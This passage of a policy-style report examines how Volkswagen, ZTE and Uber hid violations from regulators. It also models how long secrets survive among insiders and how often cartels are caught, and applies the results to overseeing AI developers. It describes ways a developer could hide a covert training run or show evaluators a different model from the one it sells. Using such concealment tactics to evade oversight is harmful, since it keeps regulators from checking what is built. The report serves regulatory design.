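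### Volkswagen's explanations

Oliver Schmidt ran the Volkswagen office in Michigan that dealt with American regulators. In *Text of the criminal complaint charging Volkswagen engineer Oliver Schmidt*, FBI agent Dinsmore (2016) quotes an email Schmidt sent a colleague on 2 April 2014, after hearing about the road tests: "It should first be decided whether we are honest." If they were not, Schmidt added, everything would stay as it was.

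Volkswagen's engineers formed a task force to prepare answers for the regulators. According to the Department of Justice's Statement of Facts, senior managers chose to hide the software while appearing to cooperate. On 28 April the task force told one of these managers what fines the company might face. In May, Schmidt emailed the head of Volkswagen's American business a document that put the maximum at $37,500 a car for 500,000 to 600,000 cars, or roughly $19 billion to $22 billion. According to the same document, changes to the cars could reduce their emissions but not bring them within the limit. Volkswagen therefore could not end the inquiry by quietly repairing the cars.

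Some outsiders had already guessed that the cars recognised laboratory tests. That April, Schmidt forwarded an email, quoted in the Department of Justice's indictment, which reported that some presenters suspected this. But Alberto Ayala, the deputy head of CARB, California's air regulator, at first took the high emissions for a technical problem. He told Handelsblatt (2016) that he had worked on it for months with Volkswagen's engineers, whom he trusted as colleagues.

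On 1 October 2014 Volkswagen's staff told CARB that driving patterns and technical issues explained the test results. According to the Qatar Tribune, they also complained at various times that CARB had tested the cars wrongly, that air pressure had distorted the readings and that the routes were inconsistent. These excuses were technical enough that CARB's engineers had to spend time checking them.

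Volkswagen also proposed a recall to update the software in cars going back to the 2009 model year. Ewing's *Inside VW's campaign of trickery* describes the recall as an apparent concession that worked as a delaying tactic. CARB and the EPA accepted Volkswagen's assurance that the update would solve the problem, and let the 2015 models go on sale. Volkswagen eventually updated 280,000 cars. The software it was giving customers around this time included the steering-wheel check, so the supposed repair made the cars better at recognising a test.

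CARB tested repaired cars and found only a limited improvement, according to The Long Tail Pipe, a blog that summarises the EPA's formal notice of violation. CARB then widened its tests to find the exact fault and to learn why the cars' diagnostic systems were not reporting the high emissions. None of Volkswagen's explanations accounted for the results.

### The approvals Volkswagen needed

Volkswagen still needed new certificates for each model year. In January 2015 CARB told the company that it would not approve the 2016 cars with 3.0-litre engines until Audi confirmed that they did not have the same problem. Audi could meet that condition with a false statement, and its staff gave one on 24 March. CARB approved the cars the next day, though they contained at least one defeat device.

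The regulators were stricter about the 2.0-litre cars and threatened not to certify the 2016 models. On 27 July, Volkswagen employees briefed managers in Germany about the threat. Dinsmore reports that they prepared a chart for the briefing that listed "Indictment?" among the possible outcomes of Schmidt's next meeting with CARB.

The two main documents differ on how senior those managers were. Dinsmore's affidavit alleges that "executive management" heard about the software and authorised its continued concealment. The Statement of Facts mentions only lower-ranking "supervisors". According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Schmidt later admitted that management had told him to seek CARB's approval without revealing the cheating.

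On 5 August, Schmidt and a colleague met a CARB official in Michigan, and Schmidt blamed the emissions on "irregularities" and "abnormalities". Ayala gave a binder of Volkswagen's technical information to CARB's engineers. Ewing recounts that a week later the engineers told Ayala the information was nonsense and that only a defeat device could explain the results. CARB also obtained a 2016 car and planned to test it.

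Volkswagen's managers approved a script that would keep the software hidden at the next meeting with CARB, on 19 August. Two days before the meeting, Schmidt wrote that another manager wanted to leave one employee out "so he would not have to consciously lie". The employee went anyway, ignored the script and told CARB that some cars behaved differently on rollers.

CARB may have learned of the cheating a day earlier. In Ewing's account, Stuart Johnson of the Michigan office admitted it to Ayala at a conference on 18 August. Ayala confirmed that Johnson was the first to admit it, according to The Truth About Cars' *Volkswagen's Diesel Whistleblower Identified in New Book* (2017). The employee in the affidavit worked in engine development, so these were probably two separate disclosures.

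Accounts differ on what forced the admission. A CARB official told Good Morning America that tests of the diagnostic system had shown the car's computer sending unexpected signals to the engine, and that Volkswagen ran out of excuses when CARB presented its findings. Ewing puts more weight on the binder and the planned test of the 2016 car. The withheld certificates probably mattered at least as much, because they meant that delay now hurt Volkswagen. In 2014 each month of discussion had let the company sell more cars, but by August 2015 further discussion was holding up the new models.

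A senior Volkswagen manager formally admitted to the defeat device on 3 September 2015, while pretending he had not known about it before. The company still did not confess to everything. When the EPA accused it on 2 November of cheating with the 3.0-litre cars as well, it denied this the same day. Audi conceded on 19 November that one undisclosed function was a defeat device. In July 2016, more than ten months after the first admission, it conceded that parts of two functions were defeat devices.

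### Deleted documents and the price of hiding

As Volkswagen prepared to confess, its American lawyers drafted an order telling employees to keep all relevant documents. They sent the text to an in-house lawyer in Germany on 26 August, but the company did not issue the order there until 1 September. In the meantime, the German lawyer twice told engineers that the order was coming and that they should check their documents. Several took this as advice to delete files before the order arrived.

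According to the Statement of Facts, about 40 employees of Volkswagen and Audi deleted thousands of documents. At least two also asked people at IAV, the engineering firm that had helped with the software, to delete theirs. On 3 September one senior manager had an assistant fetch a hard drive of managers' emails from another senior manager's office, and later asked for it to be thrown away. On 15 September the lawyer told a meeting of 30 to 40 employees to keep new data on USB drives and to save only final versions on the company's system, and only if "necessary".

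Volkswagen later recovered many of the files, but the deletions still cost it a great deal. Obstruction of justice was one of its three felonies, and it also raised the fine. US sentencing guidelines multiply a base fine, in this case $8.54 billion, by a factor that depends on a "culpability score". Volkswagen scored 11, including three points for obstruction. A score of ten or more means a minimum factor of 2, while a score of eight means 1.6:

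2 × $8.54 billion ≈ $17.1 billion

1.6 × $8.54 billion ≈ $13.7 billion

If prosecutors had started from $13.7 billion, the 20% discount and the $11 billion credit would have reduced the $2.8 billion fine to almost nothing. They are unlikely to have accepted a fine of zero, so this overstates the effect, but it gives an idea of how much a few weeks of deletions added to the fine for nine years of cheating.

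Individuals can be punished severely too. A court sentenced Schmidt to 84 months in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. The Wall Street Journal's *Ex-VW Official Admits Role in Emissions Cheating* reports that, according to his plea agreement, he learned of the software only in the summer of 2015. If so, his sentence was for a few months of concealment, though his emails from 2014 suggest that he had some idea of the problem earlier.

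### ZTE's claim that it had stopped

While under investigation in 2012, ZTE paused new shipments of American equipment and brought several items back from one Iranian customer, but none from the other. These steps looked like compliance, but that summer ZTE also had every employee involved in the Iranian sales sign a confidentiality agreement. An FBI affidavit leaked that July alleged that senior officials were trying to obstruct the Commerce Department's inquiry, according to The Register's *FBI investigates ZTE cover-up allegations* (2012).

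After ZTE resumed its business with Iran, it kept telling American authorities that it had stopped. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Factual Resume*, a statement of facts that ZTE accepted when it pleaded guilty, gives the dates of seven meetings at which ZTE's lawyers made false statements. It also lists every shipment and the value of the American goods inside. The table pairs five of the meetings with a shipment made around the same time.

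| False assurance | Shipment to an Iranian customer | American goods in the shipment |
|---|---|---|
| 26 August 2014 | 19 August 2014 (two shipments) | $12,000 |
| 2 December 2014 | 30 November 2014 | $655,000 |
| 8 July 2015 | 10 July 2015 | $3,000 |
| 20 November 2015 | 4 November 2015 | $1,000 |
| 8 January 2016 | 29 January 2016 | $283,000 |

The resumed shipments contained about $9 million of American goods. ZTE resumed shipping partly because it feared penalties under its contracts in Iran. The FBI searched offices of ZTE's American subsidiary three times in October and November 2014, but the shipments continued. The records of the new sales were probably in China, where the FBI could not search.

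### How ZTE deceived its own lawyers

Most of ZTE's false statements came from outside lawyers who believed them. Senior managers gave the lawyers false information, then reviewed and approved what they planned to tell prosecutors. This made the lies more convincing, because prosecutors had less reason to distrust a law firm than a company under investigation.

To check the facts, the lawyers asked ZTE to hire a forensic accounting firm, which searched the company's computer systems between 2013 and 2016 for sales to Iran. The lawyers passed the firm's figures to the government. But the accountants could analyse only the records they found in systems that ZTE's staff controlled.

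In January 2016 the lawyers asked ZTE to give the accountants wider access so they could finish their work. The chief executive then told three senior managers that the IT department had to hide everything about Iranian business after March 2012. ZTE assigned about 13 people to a "contract data induction team", which found the records of those sales and removed them from the databases. ZTE set the team's email accounts to delete their messages every night. Each member signed an agreement to pay 1 million renminbi, about $150,000, if they revealed what the team did.

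The cover-up worked in the sense that the accountants produced false totals and the lawyers presented them to prosecutors on 8 January and again on 18 March. By the second meeting, Commerce had blacklisted ZTE and published some of its internal documents, as *Documents Implicate China's Huawei in Concealing Sanctioned Trade* (Morris, 2016) reported that month.

On 6 April, on the company's instructions, ZTE's lawyers told the Justice Department that senior managers had lied to them. Nothing in the facts ZTE admitted indicates that the accountants or any investigator found the missing records, so the blacklisting is the most likely reason ZTE confessed. Two of its three felonies, obstruction and making a false statement, concerned the cover-up.

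### Uber's false app and dark screens

Uber, the ride-hailing company, used a program called Greyball to identify regulators who were posing as passengers to collect evidence of illegal taxi services. The program showed them a false version of the app, so they could not catch drivers by ordering a ride. Because Greyball recognised the person carrying out the test, rather than the test itself as Volkswagen's software did, a regulator could learn little from its own account, even if the same app worked normally on a stranger's phone.

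The *New York Times* exposed Greyball in March 2017. Within days, according to DW's *Uber bans secret deception tool* (2017), Uber's chief security officer, Joe Sullivan, announced that the company was banning the use of Greyball against local regulators and warned that the change would take some time.

Uber also used a "kill switch" to cut off its offices' computers from the company's servers when officials raided the offices. The evidence comes from company documents leaked to the *Guardian*. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) investigated them with other journalists and published the results in 2022 as the Uber Files. Uber used the switch at least 12 times, in France, the Netherlands, Belgium, India, Hungary and Romania, according to ITPro's *Uber 'kill switch' blocked authorities from IT systems*. ICIJ reported that the chief executive, Travis Kalanick, personally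 ordered its use during a raid in Amsterdam.

In 2015, police raiding Uber's Brussels office stopped the staff from contacting headquarters before anyone could use the company's kill switch to cut the connection. Uber was better prepared for a raid in Paris four days later. It cut access immediately and the screens went black, according to Business Reporter's *Uber uses kill switch during raids to protect data*.

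Kalanick denied that using the switch was improper, arguing that it deleted nothing permanently and protected customers' privacy and Uber's intellectual property. ICIJ's *Frequently asked questions about the Uber Files* notes that Uber acknowledged past missteps. The emails connect the switch to raids, and Kalanick's answer does not explain why officials with a right to search should have lost access, though a company can have good reasons to lock its computers remotely, such as after a theft. The leaked emails are strong evidence that Uber's executives ordered the shutdowns, but weaker evidence of what the officials missed, since the data still existed and a court could have ordered Uber to hand it over later.

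Inspectors of AI developers could face the same problem on a larger scale. A developer's staff usually reach their chips over a network, so inspectors in an office would see only what the company let its screens display. To secure evidence of a training run, they would need access to the data centre or copies of its records that the company could not alter. The Greyball case also suggests that evaluators should sometimes test models through ordinary customer accounts that the developer cannot connect to them. Otherwise, the developer could give them a different model from the one it sells.

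### When a company's own investigation can be trusted

ZTE's accountants and lawyers failed even though they were not dishonest or, as far as the admitted facts show, careless. But a company-funded investigation can also produce good evidence. Volkswagen hired the law firm Jones Day, and the Statement of Facts draws heavily on its findings, according to the BBC's *VW papers shed light on emissions scandal*. In the plea agreement, Department of Justice prosecutors credited Volkswagen with interviewing hundreds of witnesses, recovering much of what employees had deleted and reporting the deletions itself.

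Volkswagen had already confessed to the main violation, so it had less to protect. Prosecutors also rewarded its cooperation with a discount worth more than $3 billion, and they could check its findings against other witnesses. One engineer had pleaded guilty and agreed to cooperate, and two other employees were talking to the FBI in return for immunity. ZTE was still making the sales it was hiding, and its investigators had no comparable source.

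But relying on the company's own inquiry may have limited what the public learned about Volkswagen's leaders. The company had to agree to every line of the Statement of Facts, which leaves out the FBI's allegation about executive management.

Under the White House accord, AI companies are to hire outside auditors. Even strict auditors would not be enough if the company chose which records they saw. An auditor checking training compute would need figures from someone else, such as the data centre's owner, to notice that the company had removed a training run from its logs.

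Requests for documents have a similar weakness, because a company can learn from them what to destroy. Volkswagen's employees knew that a second set of records could expose them, so they asked IAV to delete its files too. Investigators do better if they approach both companies at the same time, before either can warn the other.

Withholding permission put more pressure on Volkswagen and ZTE than asking questions did, but regulators also had to reject the companies' assurances. CARB gave up its leverage twice, when it let the 2015 cars go on sale in return for a promised repair and when it approved Audi's cars the day after a false presentation. It succeeded when it withheld the certificates and kept testing. A regulator that does this will sometimes delay a company that has done nothing wrong, so it needs enough staff to test quickly.

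The proposed MONITOR Act's approval requirement would put similar pressure on an AI developer that wanted to release a model. A developer that planned to use the model only in-house would lose nothing by waiting. To put pressure on that developer, the government would have to withhold something it needed for its in-house work, such as new chips, much as Commerce did when it restricted ZTE's access to American parts.

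## How the number of insiders affects the life of a secret

Members of ZTE's data-removal team agreed to pay penalties if they talked, which suggests that the company saw every insider as a risk. A covert AI training run would also need staff who knew about it, so a regulator would want to know how large that risk is.

*On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) gives the best-known formula for estimating how long a secret will last given the number of people who know it. Grimes developed it to test conspiracy theories, such as the claim that NASA faked the Moon landings, by estimating how long so many people could have kept quiet. The formula also applies to companies' secrets, but its result depends almost entirely on one number that nobody has measured well.

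### Grimes's model

Grimes assumes that any insider may reveal the secret, on purpose or by accident, and that a single leak exposes it. Let N be the number of insiders and p the chance that a given insider leaks in a given year. That insider stays silent for the year with probability 1 − p. If the insiders act independently, all of them stay silent with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one leak during the year is

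φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Grimes then treats φ as the average number of leaks per year and assumes that leaks arrive at random, like cars at a traffic light. Under the standard model of random arrivals, called a Poisson process, the chance of no leak in t years is exp(−t · φ). The chance L that the secret has come out by year t is therefore

L = 1 − exp(−t · (1 − (1 − p)^N))

This covers only exposure from within. It leaves out road tests, audits and everything else outsiders might do.

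Grimes estimated p from three secrets of the US government. The first was PRISM, a National Security Agency (NSA) programme for spying on internet users, which the contractor Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. The second was the Tuskegee experiment, in which the Public Health Service observed Black men with syphilis in Alabama and withheld penicillin from them after doctors knew that it worked. Peter Buxtun exposed it in 1972. The third was unsound forensic work at the FBI, which Frederic Whitehurst made public in 1998. For each case, Grimes assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50% by the time the secret came out, and solved the formula for p.

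| Case | Insiders assumed | Years | Lowest value of p, per year | Chance of exposure with 200 insiders in five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 in a million | 0.4% |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 in a million | 0.4% |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million | 21% |

The last column applies each p to a secret that 200 people keep for five years. With the PRISM value, the chance of a leak in any one year is about 0.0008, which adds up to 0.004 over five years and makes L about 0.4%. With the FBI value, the yearly chance is about 0.048, the five-year total is 0.24 and L is about 21%. Depending on which value an executive trusted, they would either consider the secret safe or expect it to leak about one time in five.

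Grimes used the PRISM value to give conspiracy theories the best possible chance. At that value, about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with less than a 5% risk of exposure, compared with only 42 at the FBI value. The PRISM value gives strange results for small groups. Ross (2022), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, calculates that 100 conspirators would need about 7,327 years to reach a 95% chance of exposure. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, objects that if people leaked so rarely, there would be no gossip.

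### Counting the whole workforce

The values of p are so low partly because Grimes deliberately counted nearly everyone as an insider, to get the lowest plausible p. The 30,000 people in the PRISM case were the NSA's entire staff. The 6,700 in the Tuskegee case were the Public Health Service's officers in recent years. The 500 in the FBI case were all the bureau's forensic staff, although one of the main failures involved just 28 hair analysts.

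The estimate of p depends heavily on who counts as an insider. If only 300 people at the NSA knew about PRISM, the same calculation gives a p of about 0.041% a year, a hundred times higher. If only the 28 hair analysts knew about the FBI's problems, p rises to about 0.44% a year. At that rate, a secret with 200 insiders would have a 95% chance of coming out within five years.

*Conspiracy theories on the basis of the evidence* (Dentith, 2019) points out that Grimes also counts whole workforces when testing conspiracy theories. For the Moon landings, Grimes counts all 411,000 people who worked for NASA in 1965. Many participants in a large conspiracy might not know its purpose, or even that they were part of one.

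The two overcounts can partly cancel out, because when p is small the result depends almost entirely on N times p. If one employee in a hundred was a real insider in both the calibrating case and the case under test, N is a hundred times too large, p is a hundred times too small, and the answer is about right. But this works only if both cases use the same kind of headcount. The PRISM value of p is a chance per employee, so multiplying it by a count of real insiders, such as the 200 in the example, greatly underestimates the risk of exposure.

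### Secrets that never came out

Selection bias, by contrast, makes p look too high. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, and Ross object that all three secrets came out. Secrets that are still hidden may have more careful or more frightened insiders.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose many companies each have a secret with 40 insiders, and the true p is 0.1% a year. After ten years, about a third of the secrets have come out. A researcher can study only those, which lasted 4.7 years on average. Grimes's method would use that average to estimate p at about 0.4%, four times the true value. The error would be larger if the secrets that stayed hidden also had more discreet insiders.

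Grimes accepts that this bias may exist but considers it smaller than the error from deliberately overcounting insiders. That is plausible for PRISM, where the headcount could easily be a hundred times too high. But no one can show which error is larger without knowing how many secrets have survived, and that number is unknown. The next section describes how economists who study cartels and fraud have tried to get around this problem.

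Hagen also disputes how long the Tuskegee secret lasted. Grimes counts from 1947, because he thinks the experiment became unethical once doctors could have used penicillin. Hagen counts from 1932, because the doctors deceived the men from the beginning. A duration of 40 years lowers p from 4.2 to about 2.6 in a million. Hagen also sees the case as proof that thousands of people can keep a secret for decades, which contradicts Grimes's claim that secrets with more than 1,000 insiders soon fail. But the case is poor evidence for either side, because the Public Health Service's researchers hid the truth from the patients while publishing their results in medical journals, where other doctors could read them.

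### A probability used as a rate

The formula also contains a mathematical mistake. φ is the chance of at least one leak in a year, so it can't exceed 1, but Grimes uses it as the average number of leaks per year, which has no such limit. As a result, the average in the model never exceeds one leak a year, even if millions of people know the secret, and the predicted chance of exposure can't reach 95% in less than about three years.

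The correct calculation follows from the same assumptions. If N people must all stay silent for t years, they succeed with probability (1 − p)^(N · t), so

L = 1 − (1 − p)^(N · t) ≈ 1 − exp(−N · p · t)

Grimes calculated that a supposed plot by 714,000 drug company employees to hide a cure for cancer would have a 95% chance of being exposed within 3.17 years. The corrected formula gives about one year.

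Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, applied the model to the pandemic and measured time in weeks instead of years. With about 887,000 insiders at drug companies, the chance of exposure reached 50% in 11 weeks. The yearly version of the formula would give about 37 weeks for the same people with the same tendency to leak. A change of units should not alter the answer, but it does here because the weekly version allows up to one leak a week.

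For company secrets, this mistake usually makes little difference. With 200 insiders, five years and the FBI value of p, correcting it raises the estimated chance of exposure only from 21.3% to 21.7%.

The published correction deals with a different error. Three days after the original paper appeared, nmrqip (2016) pointed out in a comment on the journal's website, *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, that some of the paper's curves rose and then fell. The curves were supposed to show the total chance that a secret had come out by a certain date, which cannot fall because an exposed secret stays exposed. Grimes had put a shrinking number of insiders into a formula that works only for a constant number. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) instead adds up the risk year by year. It did not change the paper's main results, which assumed a constant number of insiders, and it kept the limit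 of one leak a year.

The corrected method suits companies because the number of people who know a company's secret tends to grow. Employees who leave still know the secret, and their replacements may have to learn it too. If 20 people know at the start and five more find out each year, the total after eight years is 320 insider-years, twice the total for the original 20 alone. If the risk of exposure is small, it roughly doubles too.

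### Leaks that changed nothing

Hagen shows that Grimes's assumption, that one leak is enough to expose a secret, was untrue even in the three cases behind the model. In 2006 Mark Klein, an AT&T technician, alleged that the phone company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data. Two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also revealed relevant information. These disclosures received some coverage but did not establish the spying as a fact, which Snowden later did because he brought documents.

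Before Buxtun exposed the Tuskegee experiment, a group of Black professionals that included a Public Health Service employee sent an editorial about it to the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*, and nothing happened. Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors at the FBI, who ignored them.

The probability p depends on both the chance that an insider speaks and the chance that someone with the power to act believes the disclosure. If 2% of insiders speak each year and one disclosure in ten succeeds, p is 0.2%. Evidence can matter as much as courage, as it did for the engineer who photographed the illegal pipe on the *Caribbean Princess*.

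Dentith also objects that none of the three whistleblowers was a conspirator. Snowden and Buxtun discovered what others were doing, and Whitehurst was checking colleagues' work. Hagen replies that all three worked for or within the institutions concerned, so it is fair to call them insiders. The distinction still matters for a company trying to keep a secret, because people who discover a violation by accident may be much more likely to report it than those who took part. Suppose 40 participants each have a 0.1% chance of leaking in a year, and five colleagues who find out by accident each have a 5% chance. The participants then contribute 0.04 expected leaks a year and the five colleagues 0.25. Using an average p for all 45 people would hide the fact that most of the risk comes from those five.

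### Volkswagen's silent insiders

Volkswagen offers a more realistic estimate of the number of insiders than any of Grimes's cases. The court records give no total, but roughly 40 employees deleted documents in 2015. Some of them may not have understood the software, and other people who did understand it may have deleted nothing, so 40 is only a guess at the order of magnitude.

The secret lasted about 8.8 years, from November 2006 to September 2015. For 40 insiders over that period, Grimes's method gives a p of about 0.2% a year, which is about 500 times the PRISM value and eight times the FBI value.

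But this calculation assumes that an insider exposed the secret, whereas the first evidence came from the road tests. By 30 March 2014, when the university researchers presented their results, 40 insiders would have accumulated about 296 insider-years with no known leak to a regulator. If p had been 1%, the chance of no leak in that time would have been 0.99^296, or about 5%. So a value much above 1% is implausible, but any lower value, including zero, fits the evidence. The Volkswagen case therefore supports only a maximum for p, not a minimum, which is how Grimes treats each estimate.

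| Insiders at Volkswagen | p by Grimes's method | Highest p that fits the silence |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.4% | 2% |
| 40 | 0.2% | 1% |
| 200 | 0.04% | 0.2% |

The silence ended in August 2015 with one or two disclosures to California's regulators. If there were 40 insiders, that would mean a p of roughly 2% to 4% a year over the 17 months after the road tests became public, though one or two events are too few for a reliable rate. The timing makes sense because the regulators had by then worked out much of the truth, so an insider had less to gain from staying quiet.

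Outside tests may expose a secret directly. They also make insiders more likely to talk, so a constant p cannot describe the chance that an insider talks. If a regulator relied on whistleblowers alone, without such tests, insiders would be less likely to come forward.

### Compartments

A company can reduce the number of insiders by telling most employees only what they need for their own tasks. According to Hagen, Fletcher Prouty, a liaison between the US military and the CIA in the early 1960s, described how this practice limited the damage from any one leak. If only 20 of the 200 people on a project understand its real purpose, the chance of exposure within five years falls from 21% to 2.4% at the FBI value of p.

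A company can also divide the evidence among compartments. Suppose two groups of 100 people each hold half of the evidence, and exposure requires both halves. At the same p, each group has about an 11% chance of leaking within five years, but the chance that both leak is 1.3%. The real risk would be higher, because investigators can learn from the first leak where to look for the rest, as happened at ZTE.

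Grimes (2021) argues that compartments could not protect a scientific conspiracy, because other scientists would check the false claims and find the truth. This argument is much weaker for a covert training run that produces no public model.

Secrecy also makes work harder. Jaspers (2019) describes a trade-off in covert networks between staying hidden and communicating enough to get things done. The sociologists Wayne Baker and Robert Faulkner examined this trade-off in a 1993 study of American companies that fixed prices for heavy electrical equipment in the 1950s. The case involved 40 manufacturers and more than 20 product lines, according to OpenScienceASAP's *Review of "The Social Organization of Conspiracy"*. Geis writes in *White Collar Crime* that the defendants included several vice-presidents of General Electric and Westinghouse, the industry's two largest companies.

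Baker and Faulkner reconstructed who had communicated with whom in three of the conspiracies. The switchgear and transformer conspirators needed to exchange little information, because their products were fairly standard. Large turbines were complicated machines made to order, so those conspirators had more to discuss. The switchgear and transformer networks were decentralised, which made them harder to uncover but less efficient, while the turbine network was more centralised. An efficient company doing lawful business would usually do the opposite, centralising simple work and spreading out complicated work. Baker and Faulkner concluded that the need for concealment had shaped the networks more than efficiency had, but that conspirators gave up some of this protection when the work was complicated. People with more direct contacts were also more likely to be found guilty, since more witnesses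 could testify against them.

These price-fixers were caught too, so the study cannot show which network would have stayed hidden longest. But it suggests that complicated violations are harder to compartmentalize. A large training run is more like the turbine price-fixing than the switchgear price-fixing, because engineers have to solve problems together as it proceeds.

An AI company might still have an easy way to limit the number of insiders, by not telling its engineers that the training run they were working on was illegal. If the law allowed some large runs with approval, managers could tell the engineers that the run had been approved. Only the few people who dealt with the regulator would then know the whole secret. A public register of approved runs would prevent this, because any engineer could look up the project.

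### Loyalty, shared guilt and fear

The formula assumes that insiders act independently, and Ross argues that they do not. Senior conspirators can threaten junior ones, so one person's silence makes another's more likely. In an extreme case, 200 insiders might belong to ten teams, each of which either talks or stays silent as a group. If each team is as likely to leak as one person in the original model, the secret effectively has ten insiders. At the FBI value, the chance of exposure within five years then falls from 21% to 1.2%.

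Ross also argues that people who have kept a secret for years will probably continue to keep it. Shared guilt is one likely reason. An employee who has signed a false report can't expose the secret without admitting a crime, and each further report gives them more to lose by confessing. On the *Caribbean Princess*, the only person who went to the authorities was an engineer who had taken no part in the crime.

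Loyalty can keep people quiet without any threat, especially if they think the work is justified. Hagen notes that many of the people who ran the Tuskegee experiment seem to have believed in it even after penicillin became available. At Volkswagen, even employees who objected to the software kept their complaints inside the company for years. Staff at an AI company might keep quiet about a covert run if they thought the legal limit was foolish. But if they thought the model could kill people, p might be far higher than in any of these cases.

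Fear of punishment usually discourages insiders from exposing a company's secret. The FBI dismissed Whitehurst, and the US government prosecuted Drake. Robbins points out that two of Grimes's three cases come from law enforcement and the security services, where secrecy is part of the job and breaking it can bring severe penalties. Most AI companies cannot threaten their staff with prison, so the PRISM value is probably too low for them, even apart from its inflated headcount. Once investigators arrive, fear can instead lead insiders to confess, because those who expect others to confess may want to do so first.

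Suppose 100 people knew that a training run was illegal, and the company running it had to keep it secret for two years. If each person had a 0.2% chance per year of exposing it, the chance that at least one would do so is about 33%. If each had a 1% chance per year, the highest value that fits the silence of 40 insiders at Volkswagen, the chance of exposure is about 87%. But Volkswagen's record fits a yearly chance close to zero equally well, in which case the staff would be very unlikely to expose the training run.

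## How long hidden violations last

Insiders are not the only people who expose violations, so a regulator would want to know the overall exposure rate, which is the chance per year that anyone exposes an ongoing violation. Economists have tried to estimate it from accounting fraud and from price-fixing cartels, which are groups of companies that secretly agree on prices or divide up customers.

If the exposure rate h never changes, the chance that a violation stays hidden for t years is

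S = exp(−h · t)

and the average violation lasts 1/h years. At a rate of 20% a year, that is five years. A researcher who knew how long violations last on average could therefore work backwards to the exposure rate.

But researchers only know how long a violation lasted if it came to light. Suppose 100 companies are each hiding a violation. Fifty are careless and have an exposure rate of 30% a year, and 50 are careful and have a rate of 2%. After ten years, investigators have exposed about 48 of the careless companies and nine of the careful ones. Those 57 violations lasted 3.1 years on average, from which a researcher would estimate an exposure rate of about 32% a year. The other 43 violations are still hidden, and a careful company's violation stays hidden for 50 years on average.

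### What the duration of exposed cartels shows

Competition authorities need an exposure rate to decide how large a fine must be to deter cartels. Bryant and Eckard (1991) produced the first widely used estimate in *Price Fixing*. They assumed that cartels form at random moments and that every cartel has the same constant chance of ending, so the best estimate of the rate is roughly one divided by the average duration. From the durations of 184 cartels convicted in the United States between 1961 and 1988, they calculated that federal authorities had at most a 13% to 17% chance of indicting a given cartel in a given year.

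Others have repeated the calculation elsewhere. Combe, Monnier and Legal (2008), in *Cartels*, obtained 12.9% to 13.3% from 86 European Commission convictions. García-Verdugo, Merino and Martín (2019), in *Probability of cartel detection in Spain*, obtained 10.7%. The newest estimate is much higher. Galano and García Oré (2026), in *Probability of Cartel Detection*, studied 44 Peruvian cartels that lasted 3.5 years on average, and put the chance at 25% a year, with a range of 18% to 31%. (In the formula above, that is a rate of about 0.29, because cartels exposed early in the year are no longer there to expose later.)

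Peru's higher figure does not show that its investigators are better, because the method treats short durations as a sign of effective enforcement, whatever their cause. When Galano and García Oré split their sample, they estimated an exposure rate of 61% a year under Peru's first competition law and 17% under the law that replaced it in 2008. Companies did not begin asking for leniency in return for information until the second law was in force. If those confessions uncovered old, stable cartels, the average duration would have risen and the estimated exposure rate would have fallen, even as the authority improved.

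Another problem is that the official start of a cartel is usually the earliest date for which investigators have proof, or a date the companies negotiated with them. Cartels have probably lasted longer than the files show, so the true rates are probably lower.

### Cartels that end on their own

The method's most serious flaw is that cartels also collapse without any help from the authorities, for instance because the market changes or a member cheats on the others. Harrington and Wei (2017), in *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us About the Duration of All Cartels?*, separated the two ways of ending. Let c be the chance that a cartel collapses in a given year and d the chance that the authority discovers it while it is active. The cartel survives the year with probability

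(1 − c) · (1 − d)

The durations of discovered cartels show how often cartels end, but not how often they are discovered. Suppose 15% of cartels end each year. If discovery ends about 14% of cartels a year and collapse ends 1%, the authority eventually finds about 94% of all cartels. If discovery ends 1% and collapse about 14%, it finds about 7%. (Both results assume that a cartel that has just collapsed is as easy to discover as an active one.) The discovered cartels will have lasted 6.7 years on average in both cases, so nobody can tell from the case files which one is true.

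The familiar figure of about 15% a year is therefore an estimate of how often cartels end for any reason, and only an upper limit on how often authorities catch them. Harrington and Wei list several studies that misread it, including one of Harrington's own. They also cite a brief to a US appeals court that used the American and European estimates to argue that more than two-thirds of cartel activity goes undetected. The estimates don't support that conclusion, though it may be true.

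Harrington and Wei also showed that selection bias can work in either direction. If some cartels are easier to discover than others, the files contain too many of them, and the average duration looks too short. If some cartels are less stable than others, many of them collapse before anyone notices, and the average looks too long. If all cartels have the same chances of collapse and discovery, the average is right, even though many cartels are missing from the files.

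The size of the bias was estimated from 224 discovered American cartels that formed between 1960 and 1985 and lasted 5.8 years on average. The estimate started with a wide range of possible collapse and discovery rates, then gave more weight to combinations that fitted the observed durations. The average for discovered cartels could be up to 15% too low or 10% too high as an estimate for all cartels. About 17% of cartels ended each year.

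This suggests that selection bias has little effect on estimates of how long cartels last. But the result depends partly on Harrington and Wei's assumptions. They set the average discovery rate between 2.5% and 20% a year and excluded distributions with many cartels that almost never collapse or get caught. The careful companies in the earlier example would belong to such a group.

Legal cartels give a rough idea of how often cartels collapse without pressure from investigators. Harrington and Wei cite an estimate that only 4% of Finland's legal manufacturing cartels ended each year between 1951 and 1990. If illegal cartels collapsed on their own at the same rate, discovery would end roughly 14% a year, which is most of the 17%. But illegal cartels probably collapse more often, because their members cannot negotiate openly or go to court when someone cheats.

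### Firms caught more than once

Biologists face a similar problem when they count animals they cannot see, and they use a method called capture-recapture. They might catch 100 fish in a lake, mark them and put them back. If a later catch of 80 fish includes 20 marked ones, about a quarter of the fish in the lake have marks, so the lake holds about 400.

Ormosi (2014), in *A Tip of the Iceberg?*, applied it to companies, which return to business after an authority has caught them and sometimes join another cartel. In the working-paper version, Ormosi (2011) used 492 companies that the European Commission caught between 1984 and 2005, of which 94 were repeat offenders. Each company has a record of ones and zeros showing the years in which the Commission caught it. Suppose the Commission catches a company in one year, misses it in the next and catches it again in the third. If the rates do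 not change, the chance of this happening after the first capture is

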